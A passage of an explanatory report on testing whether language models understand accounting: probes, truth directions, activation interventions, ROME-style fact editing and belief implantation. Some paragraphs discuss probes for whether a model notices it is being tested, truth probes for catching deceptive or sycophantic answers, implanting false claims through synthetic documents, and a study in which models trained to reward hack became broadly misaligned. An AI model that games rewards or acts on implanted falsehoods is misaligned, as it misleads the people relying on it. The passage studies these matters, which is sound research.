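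The correlation is somewhat expected, because the probe and the fine-tuned model solve nearly the same problem. Both learn from the same places, sorted into the same groups under different names. But fine-tuning changed all the weights, so a model could have learned to reach "crab" through its own answer, "Europe". Recall should then have been the better predictor, and it wasn't, so the result is still evidence about how fine-tuning works.

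The study is weaker evidence that linear readability causes the generalisation, because the researchers measured readability but didn't change it. Their controls also don't test how much can be inferred from the names alone. They dropped two relations about the first and last letters of words, but Garg's results show that the spelling of a place name can reveal a lot about its location. They measured recall by having the model choose among a relation's possible answers, which is closer to recognition.

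### The search for a truth direction

Some researchers have looked for a single direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. A tester could use such a truth direction to check an accounting claim without trusting the model's answer.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes how Burns and colleagues found a candidate truth direction in a model's internal activity without labelled examples, by using the constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Marks and Tegmark later reported that a truth direction learned on one subject also worked on others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the main objection, from Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that early truth probes failed on simple negations. These probes may therefore have detected something that only correlated with truth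 in their training data.

Garg's text-only baseline gives some support to both sides. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, a program that saw only the wording was right 97 to 99 percent of the time, so a probe's high score there means little. But when Garg trained that program on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to chance. The published truth probes scored 97 percent on the same transfer, which wording can't explain.

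Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for where this generalisation fails. They probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights, using statements that took more and more steps to check. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

Probes scored nearly perfectly on simple facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from the early layers onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on these statements misclassified almost all of their negated versions, labelling true ones false and false ones true. It classified both kinds correctly only in the middle layers. A probe built at layer 7 because of the excellent score there would therefore fail on sentences containing "not".

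Counting caused a more lasting failure. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on this task, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the count was right, but the direction learned from two-city lists did not capture it. Poulis and colleagues found that performance began to fall with lists of three cities. With only two, a model can treat the statement as two separate facts.

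Arithmetic followed the same pattern. In later layers, probes worked well on sums with one operation, but probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Most accounting totals require more steps. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so the probes may have scored poorly because the models had not calculated the totals by the end of the statement. Models that write out their reasoning may calculate totals later, as they write.

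The truth direction also changed when the researchers put the instruction "Is the following correct?" before each simple fact. In some layers, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. But the instruction sometimes helped. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without it, but averaged 0.96 on them with it. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that truth probes failed on negations and on questions from a different collection, but mostly still worked when the language changed between formal and informal.

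Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models contain many truth directions, from general ones that work across subjects to specific ones that work for a single kind of statement, which could reconcile these results. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its earlier answer to agree with a user.

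A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them, including the sycophantic lies, so a general direction existed even though training on one kind at a time had failed to find it. The researchers then removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. These probes worked on their own kind of statement but were close to chance on the others. Together, the two results are strong evidence that one model can have both general directions and directions specific to one kind of statement.

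The general direction may be useful for detecting falsehoods even if the model doesn't rely on it. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along different directions and compared the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7 percent. Both effects are small, and the general direction may have lowered the odds because it came partly from examples of sycophancy.

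Accounting conventions create another problem for truth probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained only on prompts where the true answer was also the answer the prompt called for. This training doesn't distinguish the two, so the probes may fail when the two answers differ, even though the truth is still linearly readable. A truth probe trained on ordinary bookkeeping would have the same weakness, because the correct entry is always the usual one. Its training data should include exercises that change a rule, for example by swapping debits and credits, so that the usual entry is sometimes false.

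### How the prompt changes the result

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes meant to show whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build these probes by subtracting the average activations on prompts that look like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, paired them in all 36 combinations, and used the same tasks in every pair.

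Directions built from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, equivalent to an angle of about 68 degrees. The wording around the tasks therefore affected the direction far more than the tasks did.

The choice of wording could even reverse a conclusion. Noël calculated how the probe's score changed with model size across four versions of Qwen2.5. The score rose with size for 21 of the 36 pairs of prompts and fell for the other 15, with correlations from −0.99 to +0.94. A correlation across four models can easily be due to chance, but each pair gave similar results on separate halves of the test questions. Two other model families also produced both rising and falling scores. Adding more test questions would not fix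 this. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs at least nine pairs of prompts, even on favourable assumptions.

An accounting probe built only from prompts like "Is this account an asset?" could have the same fault. Testers should therefore build it from several kinds of text, such as invoices, ledger lines and questions, and report its score on each.

### Checking whether the model uses the information

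To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change that part of the activations and check whether the answer changes as predicted. In the experiment on months and addition, researchers did this by copying activations from one question into another.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how badly a good probe can fail this test. They trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 names and prompts such as "[name] was born in 19". They then took a person born in, say, the 1920s and another born in the 1980s, and replaced the part of the first person's activations that lay along the probe's direction, *v*, with the second person's:

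new activations = old activations + (second person's value along v − first person's value along v) × v

If the model uses that direction for birth years, its prediction for the first person should move towards the 1980s. The prediction barely moved when the direction came from an ordinary probe, even though that probe had fitted the birth years better than any alternative. The typical distance between the predicted decade and the second person's birth decade was 3.7 decades, the same as with no change.

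The cause is the way the probe sets its weights. Along each of the main directions of variation, the weight is

weight = covariance with birth year / (variance of the activations + λ/n)

where *n* is the number of examples and λ sets a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has no penalty, so λ is zero. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a real covariance of 1 with birth year. Another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001, and has a chance covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the meaningless direction dominates. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.001.

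With a suitable penalty, the typical distance fell from 3.7 to 2.7 decades, close to the 2.5 the researchers got by searching directly for the direction with the best effect. In the birth-year experiment, testing on new people would also have revealed the ordinary probe's problem, because its error rose sharply. But in a small network trained on an artificial task, the ordinary probe remained about ten times more accurate than the penalised one on new data, even though changing the activity along its direction still had almost no effect on the output. Accuracy on new data therefore doesn't show whether a probe's direction affects the output, which has to be tested by intervening. The formula applies to probes that predict numbers, and Emneby and colleagues leave classifiers for future work.

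Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a separate network to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice, once by their weight in the probe and once by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to small changes in them. Only about 12 percent of the top features appeared in both rankings.

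Removing the shared features changed between 13 and 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. Still, a feature's weight in the probe is a poor guide to its effect on the model. The changes didn't make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", whether or not the statement was true.

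A convincing intervention needs a specific prediction and a comparison with random changes of the same size. It should not change unrelated answers, since damage to the whole model would also change the answer being tested. The new activations should be within their normal range, because unnatural values can trigger parts of a network that normally play no role. Emneby and colleagues copied values from real examples for this reason.

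### A proposed probe for account types

The following proposed experiment has not been published. It would test whether a model represents an account's type (asset, liability, equity, income or expense) and whether it uses that information to choose between debit and credit.

The tester collects about 40 account descriptions of each type, places each in several kinds of text, and records the model's activations at the end of the description. The probe is the same softmax classifier as before, with a penalty on its weights, and the tester chooses the layer without using the test accounts. When dividing the data, the tester keeps related accounts, such as "prepaid rent" and "prepaid insurance", in the same set. Otherwise the probe could succeed on the test accounts by recognising the word "prepaid".

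With five equally common account types, guessing scores 20 percent, but a probe with partial information can score much higher. A probe that detects only whether a debit or a credit increases an account would score 40 percent, because it could not separate assets from expenses, or liabilities, equity and income from one another. If it also detected whether the account belongs on the balance sheet or the income statement, it would score 80 percent without distinguishing liabilities from equity. The tester should therefore report which types the probe confuses as well as the overall score.

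| Control | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for key words | Every "payable" account gets one random type, every "deposit" account another | Whether the probe could succeed by memorising words |
| Text-only classifier | A program that sees the same descriptions but no activations | How much the wording gives away |
| Misleading names | Prepaid expense (an asset), unearned revenue (a liability) | Whether the probe follows the name or the type |
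| Same words, different order | "The amount Northgate owes Eastbrook" and "the amount Eastbrook owes Northgate", in Eastbrook's books | Whether the activations reflect who owes whom |

The tester assigns random labels to key words rather than whole account names because the test accounts are new, and a probe could not predict random labels for names it has never seen. In the last row, the amount is an asset in the first case and a liability in the second, but a program that only counts words can't tell the two cases apart. The tester should vary the company names so that the probe can't learn a fixed phrase.

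*Structured but Silent* (2026) suggests that the misleading names could be an informative test. It trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify which kinds of capability a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deceptive wording. The probes were right about the disguised feature 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for classifiers that saw only the text.

If the probe passes these controls, the tester can swap the part of two accounts' activations that the probe reads. With the swap in place, the tester can ask the model whether an increase in either account is a debit or a credit, and whether that account belongs on the balance sheet or the income statement.

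| Change | Side of an increase | Financial statement |
|---|---|---|
| Asset to liability | Debit becomes credit | Stays the balance sheet |
| Asset to expense | Stays debit | Balance sheet becomes income statement |

If the answers match both rows, the model uses account type. If they match only the first row, the probe has probably found the debit or credit side instead. Asking two questions also reduces the problem of shared output words, which complicated the study of German articles.

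The tester can also adapt Mehri and Schütze's experiment to test whether the model's knowledge of account types is active. An imaginary novel might give all assets the emblem of a crab, all liabilities that of a zebra, and each remaining type another animal. After fine-tuning on ten accounts of each type, the model has to name the emblems of accounts it wasn't trained on, where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Prepaid rent is a particularly useful test case. If the model correctly answers that prepaid rent is an asset but gives it the emblem for expenses, it can recall that fact but has not used it to learn the new rule.

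## Editing a stored fact and checking what else changes

Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a different answer about a chosen fact. If the fact is connected to the rest of the model's knowledge, answers that depend on it should change too, while unrelated facts stay the same. Suppose a researcher edits the date from which companies had to apply IFRS 16, the lease standard, so that the model gives 2021 instead of 2019. If the model uses the date to decide how to record a lease, it should now leave a 2019 office lease off the balance sheet. If it still records an asset, it may have stored that treatment separately from the date, or the edit may have changed only its answers to questions about the date.

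### Where a model might store a fact

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that the feed-forward part has almost the same mathematical form as a key-value memory, which returns a stored value when it receives a matching key. On this view, a key responds to a pattern in the text, and its value makes the tokens that usually follow that pattern more likely.

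Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of a model that matter when it recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In a normal run, the researchers record the model's activations. Next, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which makes the right answer, "Seattle", less likely. They then repeat the noisy run but restore the recorded activations for one token at one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

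effect = p(Seattle, with noise and restored activations) − p(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes processing the subject's name.

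### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues tested this idea with an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix, *W*, in one feed-forward layer. When the model processes "Space Needle", the layer multiplies *W* by a list of numbers, the key *k*\*. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes *W* so that multiplying it by the same key gives a new value, *v*\*.

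ROME gets the key by averaging the layer's activations at the end of the subject's name over about 50 short random contexts. It finds the new value by searching for one that makes the model predict "Paris" but barely changes what it predicts after "Space Needle is a". It then changes the matrix in a single step:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the difference between ROME's target value and the layer's current output. *C* describes how strongly each part of the key is usually active, and which parts are active together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by the inverse of *C* concentrates the change on parts of the key that are rarely active in other text.

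Suppose, for example, that a key has only two numbers, the key for "Space Needle" is (1, 1), and the layer's single output has to rise by 1. In ordinary text the first number tends to be much larger in magnitude, so *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.01, 1) and the denominator is 1.01, so ROME adds about 0.01 to the first weight and 0.99 to the second. The output for "Space Needle" rises by 1. The output for a subject with the key (1, 0) rises by only about 0.01, but the output for a subject with the key (0, 1) rises by about 0.99. The edit has little effect on typical subjects but can still change the output for an unusual subject with a similar key.

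Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert false statements into a model, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more likely than the old one. They also checked whether the edit held when they reworded the prompt, and whether similar subjects, such as the physicist Robert Millikan, kept their original answers. In GPT-2 XL, all of ROME's edits succeeded. The edited model favoured the new answer for 96 percent of reworded prompts and the old answer for 75 percent of similar subjects, compared with 78 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded every time, but only 40 percent of similar subjects kept their answers.

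ROME edits a fact in only one direction. After it changes the location a model gives for the Space Needle, changing which landmark the model names for Seattle takes a separate edit. This matches the earlier finding that models often can't recall a fact in reverse.

### A successful edit doesn't show where the fact was

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ROME's success confirms, as it seems to, that the middle feed-forward layers hold the facts. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had already learned. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that standard editing methods change. If location matters, ROME should edit a fact best at the layer where tracing found it.

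A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent.

ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the share explained. They suggest that because each layer adds to a running total, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing would then show where a model carries a fact, which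 can differ from where an edit can change the answer.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness in a model with 7 billion weights. Probes had picked out 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer, and simple edits there worked much better than edits to random heads. They then searched for the best possible edit at each location. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. When they edited one head at a time, five of 24 randomly picked heads could each make the model about as truthful as training that wasn't limited to particular heads. Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a fact, but the result shows that even a very small and effective edit can be poor evidence of where something is located in a model.

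Theories disagree about what feed-forward layers do. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that such a layer is mathematically equivalent to a memory that adds its stored associations together, so each one slightly interferes with the others. In small networks, they edited facts almost perfectly by replacing the whole feed-forward layer with one built for the new set of facts. When they used earlier editing methods to change a tenth of the facts, scores fell as low as about 30 percent.

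*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that instead stored facts in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each subject. The feed-forward layer only selected the part of the embedding that answered the question. When the researchers supplied embeddings for an entirely new set of facts, the layer worked on them without further training. Large models may well use both mechanisms. If they store some facts in embeddings, an editor like ROME may override the original fact without removing it.

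### How scoring makes edits look better

Researchers who edit models usually report four measures: whether the model gives the new answer, whether it does so when the question is reworded, whether unrelated facts stay the same, and whether facts that follow from the edited one change too. Even the first and simplest measure depends heavily on how researchers score it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that models had answered wrongly. Under the scoring common in earlier research, about 96 percent of edits succeeded. When Llama 2 7B had to answer as it would in ordinary use, only 38.5 percent succeeded.

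The methods in that average ranged from 1 percent for GRACE to 58.5 percent for ROME and 61 percent for a form of fine-tuning. Average success on Meng and colleagues' own test also fell, from 96.5 to 55.7 percent, so the new questions weren't the main cause of the drop.

The usual scoring helps the model in several ways. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when Yang and colleagues removed this help. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it. WISE is an editing method that adds a separate memory to the network.

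| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

The third row removes teacher forcing, in which the scorer feeds in the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next token. In normal use, the model continues from its own tokens, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. Suppose an edit should change a date from 1 January 2019 to 1 January 2021, and the day, month and year are one token each. If the edit has no effect, the model still predicts "1" and "January" correctly under teacher forcing, so it scores 67 percent.

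Teacher forcing, which supplies the earlier tokens of the expected answer, can also let a model pick up the answer partway through. Given the token "Massachusetts", it will probably continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured this in an unedited Llama 3 8B, using questions designed to check whether unrelated facts survive an edit. Under teacher forcing, the model predicted 40.6 percent of the expected tokens on questions it had answered correctly in its own words. It still predicted 37.6 percent on questions it had got wrong, so the measure barely distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't.

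Cutting off the model's output at the length of the correct answer inflated the scores even more. When the output wasn't cut off, edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. A user would count that as a failure, but it doesn't mean the new fact is missing. The last row of the table is therefore a good guide to how useful the editors are, but it probably underestimates how often they inserted the fact.

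Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another in each of three models. Average success fell to 9.3 percent. Fine-tuning reached 40.5 percent, while the other methods averaged about 3 percent. In a smaller experiment, later edits undid earlier ones. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and newer editing methods may work better. This is a serious problem for a firm that wants to update a thousand tax thresholds by editing. It is less serious for a tester, who can make one edit, ask the questions and restore the original weights.

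### Wanted and unwanted changes

Editing one fact can require changes to others, which researchers call ripple effects. If a footballer moves to another club, the player's league may change, but not the player's nationality. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of such changes, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to make them consistently. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026), Moteu Ngoli and Kouagou built questions from logical rules that connect an edited fact to others. ROME and fine-tuning inserted the edited facts accurately, but scores were up to 24 percent lower on facts that followed logically from the edits.

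Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured wanted and unwanted changes together:

wanted changes = consequences that changed correctly / consequences that should change

unwanted changes = right answers the edit made wrong / facts that should stay the same

On average, five editing methods tested on GPT-J changed 62.5 percent of the facts they should have changed and 64.7 percent of the facts they should have left alone. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, changed 66.8 percent of the first group and 71.2 percent of the second.

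These figures look much worse than Meng and colleagues' results for ROME, partly because the tests differ. Meng and colleagues tested facts about other subjects and counted a fact as intact if the old answer was still more likely than the one the edit had inserted. Huang and colleagues included other facts about the edited subject and counted any changed answer as damage. Facts about the same subject are probably the hardest to protect, because ROME's key depends on the subject's name. GPT-J is an old and fairly small model, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

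An edit can also damage facts that have no obvious connection to it. For example, an edit to a political fact may change an answer about music. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, predicted much of this damage from how similar the model's activations for the edited fact and the other fact were before the edit. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and damage ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. The researchers chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of damage, which tends to raise such correlations, so a random sample would probably give lower values. Testers can still reasonably use the method to choose control questions. After an edit to the date of IFRS 16, the dates of other accounting standards would be a harder check than the capital of France.

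### How firmly a model holds an implanted claim

ROME inserts a short statement by changing a single matrix. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on many generated documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers, that all present a claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with direct editing and with prompting. One claim they tried to implant in Llama 3.3 70B was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

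For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then generated 40,000 documents consistent with that description. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without them the model brought up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. For direct editing, they split the description into single statements and inserted these into the model with AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive prompts and used the one that worked best.

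Slocum and colleagues judged how deeply a model held a claim by three criteria. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The second is robustness, or whether the model maintains the claim under criticism and in debate. The third is whether the model represents the claim internally the way it represents true statements, which the researchers checked with probes.

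They tested 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility. Some described events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others described events before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. The rest were either subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, or blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

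| Method | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | On ordinary truth probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually used the claim | Often gave it up | Mostly resembled a true statement |
| Direct editing | Rarely used it | Gave it up | Weak resemblance |
| Synthetic documents | Usually used it, except for blatant falsehoods | Mostly kept it, except for blatant falsehoods | Mostly resembled a true statement, except for blatant falsehoods |

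Synthetic documents did best overall. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, asking for more reasoning did little to weaken the implanted claims. The model's reasoning mentioned 350°F as common advice for baking a cake, but its answer was still 450°F.

However, a claim could influence some answers and not others. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A tester who asked only for calculations would have concluded that the model consistently treated the law as true.

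The researchers also trained stricter probes to find any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, these probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model rejects the claim. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probes may have picked up a trace of the writing style.

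The comparison probably favours synthetic documents. The descriptions used to generate them included possible implications of each claim, so the model may have read some of the consequences instead of working them out. AlphaEdit also had to insert many separate statements into one model, and Yang and colleagues found that editing methods can perform badly when they make many changes. The study shows that training on varied documents can make a model use a claim much like ordinary knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that the model derived the consequences from the claim.

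A more recent experiment suggests that even a claim a model repeats and applies may not replace what it learned earlier. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score, as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but when further training taught them to do it, they still became broadly misaligned, as models not trained on the documents do. Describing reward hacking as acceptable during that later training prevented the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents add new associations predictably but do not easily override existing ones. They tested an attitude rather than a fact, so the finding may not fully apply to dates and thresholds.

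### Putting the false fact in the prompt

Teaching a model facts with synthetic documents normally requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by the fact it assumed, and then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

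A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. When the original model followed a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source, so much of the increase reflects a change in how the model presents the fact. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts.

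The new method worked about as well as separate training for each fact on some indirect questions, but its effects were weaker when a user pushed back. However, models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the new model kept most of this ability. A tester who uses synthetic documents should therefore check whether the edited model accepts false statements more readily in general.

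### Moving the date of IFRS 16

The accounting edit from the start of this section changes the date on which IFRS 16 became compulsory from 1 January 2019 to 1 January 2021 and leaves everything else the same. We can trace its effects on a company that reports under IFRS and adopts each standard only when it has to. On 1 January 2019, the company signs the three-year office lease from the earlier comparison of lease standards, with payments of 10,000 a year and a present value of 27,232.

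| Question | Before the edit | After a consistent edit | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From what date was IFRS 16 compulsory? | 1 January 2019 | 1 January 2021 | Success |
| Which calendar year was the first in which companies had to use IFRS 16? | 2019 | 2021 | Rewording |
| What lease asset does the company record at the start? | 27,232 | 0 | Consequence |
| What does the lease cost in 2019? | 10,439 | 10,000 | Consequence |
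| What asset would it record if the lease began on 1 January 2021? | 27,232 | 27,232 | Whether the edit goes too far |
| What asset would a listed American company record for the 2019 lease under US GAAP? | 27,232 | 27,232 | Unrelated rule |
| When did the standard-setter publish IFRS 16? | January 2016 | January 2016 | Another fact about the same subject |
| From what year was the new revenue standard, IFRS 15, compulsory? | 2018 | 2018 | A similar subject |

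The two consequence questions need the 2021 lease as a control. A model that had stopped recording any lease assets would answer both questions correctly but get the 2021 lease wrong.

The questions about the company's lease shouldn't mention IFRS 16, so that the model has to identify which standard applies. Such questions are difficult for an editing method like ROME, which attaches the new date to the name "IFRS 16". If that name appears in neither the question nor the model's reasoning, the model may never use the edited association. Testers should therefore ask each question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with written reasoning. If only the reasoned answer is right, the model can apply the new date to the lease once its reasoning names the standard.

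With synthetic documents, the researcher would generate guides, news reports and company announcements that give 2021 as the date. These documents shouldn't include a worked example of a 2019 lease, or the consequence questions would no longer be held-out cases. Some consequence questions have no definite answer. For example, the edit doesn't determine whether the standard-setter would still have simplified the treatment of Covid-related rent reductions in 2020 if IFRS 16 had not yet been compulsory. The researcher should either leave such questions out or settle them in the documents.

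A date is much easier to change than the debit rule because it belongs to one named standard, and a false date resembles the plausible invented events that Slocum and colleagues implanted most successfully. The rule that an increase in an asset is a debit applies to thousands of accounts and has no single subject for ROME to edit. Reversing it for assets alone would also unbalance many entries. If a company bought a van with a loan, for example, the increases in the asset and the liability would both be credits. Meng and colleagues did not study logical or numerical knowledge, and Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts rather than connected systems of belief. For the debit rule, stating a changed rule in the prompt is still the better test.

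### What an edit reveals about natural knowledge

Suppose the edited model gives 2021 as the date but still records an asset of 27,232 for the 2019 lease. The original model may have stored "2019 lease, record an asset" as a separate fact. Alternatively, the model may be unable to work out from any date whether to record an asset, or the editor may have put the new date somewhere the model doesn't use when it records a lease.

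The tester can check whether the unedited model can reason from the false date by stating that date in the prompt. If the model then gives an asset of zero, it can work out the consequence. If it doesn't, the tester can learn little from the failure after the edit about how the model stored the date.

A tester can check the editing method by using it to insert a date for an invented lease standard in an invented country, about which the model has no older answers. Suppose the model works out 90 percent of the consequences when the prompt gives the date, but only 30 percent after the edit to IFRS 16. If it gets 85 percent right after the edit to the invented standard, the method can connect a new date to its consequences, and the model's existing knowledge about IFRS 16 is probably interfering. If it again gets only 30 percent right, the editing method is more likely to be the cause of the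 low score.

The tester should also run the procedure with the true date, for example by training the model on documents that give 2019. Any damage to unrelated answers must then come from the procedure, because the fact has not changed.

If the consequences change, and neither the edit nor the documents stated them, that is good evidence that the edited model uses the date when it records leases. It is weaker evidence about the original model, which probably learned the real date from thousands of texts that also included worked examples of leases. The original model may have answered from those examples without using the date, and an edit that stops it from relying on remembered answers could force it to work them out instead. Comparing the two models on unfamiliar leases, with unusual terms and start dates close to the change, would help to show whether the original model was already using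 the date.

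## What tests of accounting work have found

Outside researchers can't probe or edit the weights of most commercial models, so tests of these models on accounting work are based only on their answers. The tests range from exam questions to closing a company's books, and several come from companies that sell accounting software or AI training data. A high score shows that a model can do the work in the test, but it is evidence that the model has learned a general rule only if a model relying on remembered exercises or surface patterns would have scored lower.

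### Professional exams

In an early test, reported in *The ChatGPT Artificial Intelligence Chatbot*, Wood, Achhpilia and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 28,085 questions from course assessments and textbook test banks, with data from 186 institutions in 14 countries. Students averaged 76.7 percent on the assessments. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 in January 2023, averaged 47.5 percent, or 56.5 percent with partial credit.

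*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 averaged 85.1 percent on questions for four professional qualifications, enough to pass all of them. GPT-3.5 averaged 53.1 percent on the same exams. Switching to GPT-4 added 16.5 points, giving it ten solved examples added 6.6, and letting it reason in steps, use a calculator and search the web added 8.9. In the exam for public accountants, this last change helped much more on questions about applying rules than on questions about remembering them. GPT-4 had therefore probably already learned many of the rules but made mistakes in the calculations, although web searches may also have supplied rules it had not learned.

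The questions came from exam preparation materials, so copies may have been in the training text. All were multiple-choice, so a model only had to recognise the right answer and could gain marks by guessing. The result rules out blind guessing, but a model could have reached it by remembering questions, matching surface patterns, applying general rules or some mixture of these.

### Reproducing entries from real ledgers

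Private ledgers are a better source of held-out cases. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested whether 12 models could reproduce 118 journal entries for crypto-asset transactions, taken from the books of seven organisations. The researchers work for Entendre Finance, which sells accounting software. They published the benchmark in September 2026 and tested models that were recent at the time, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

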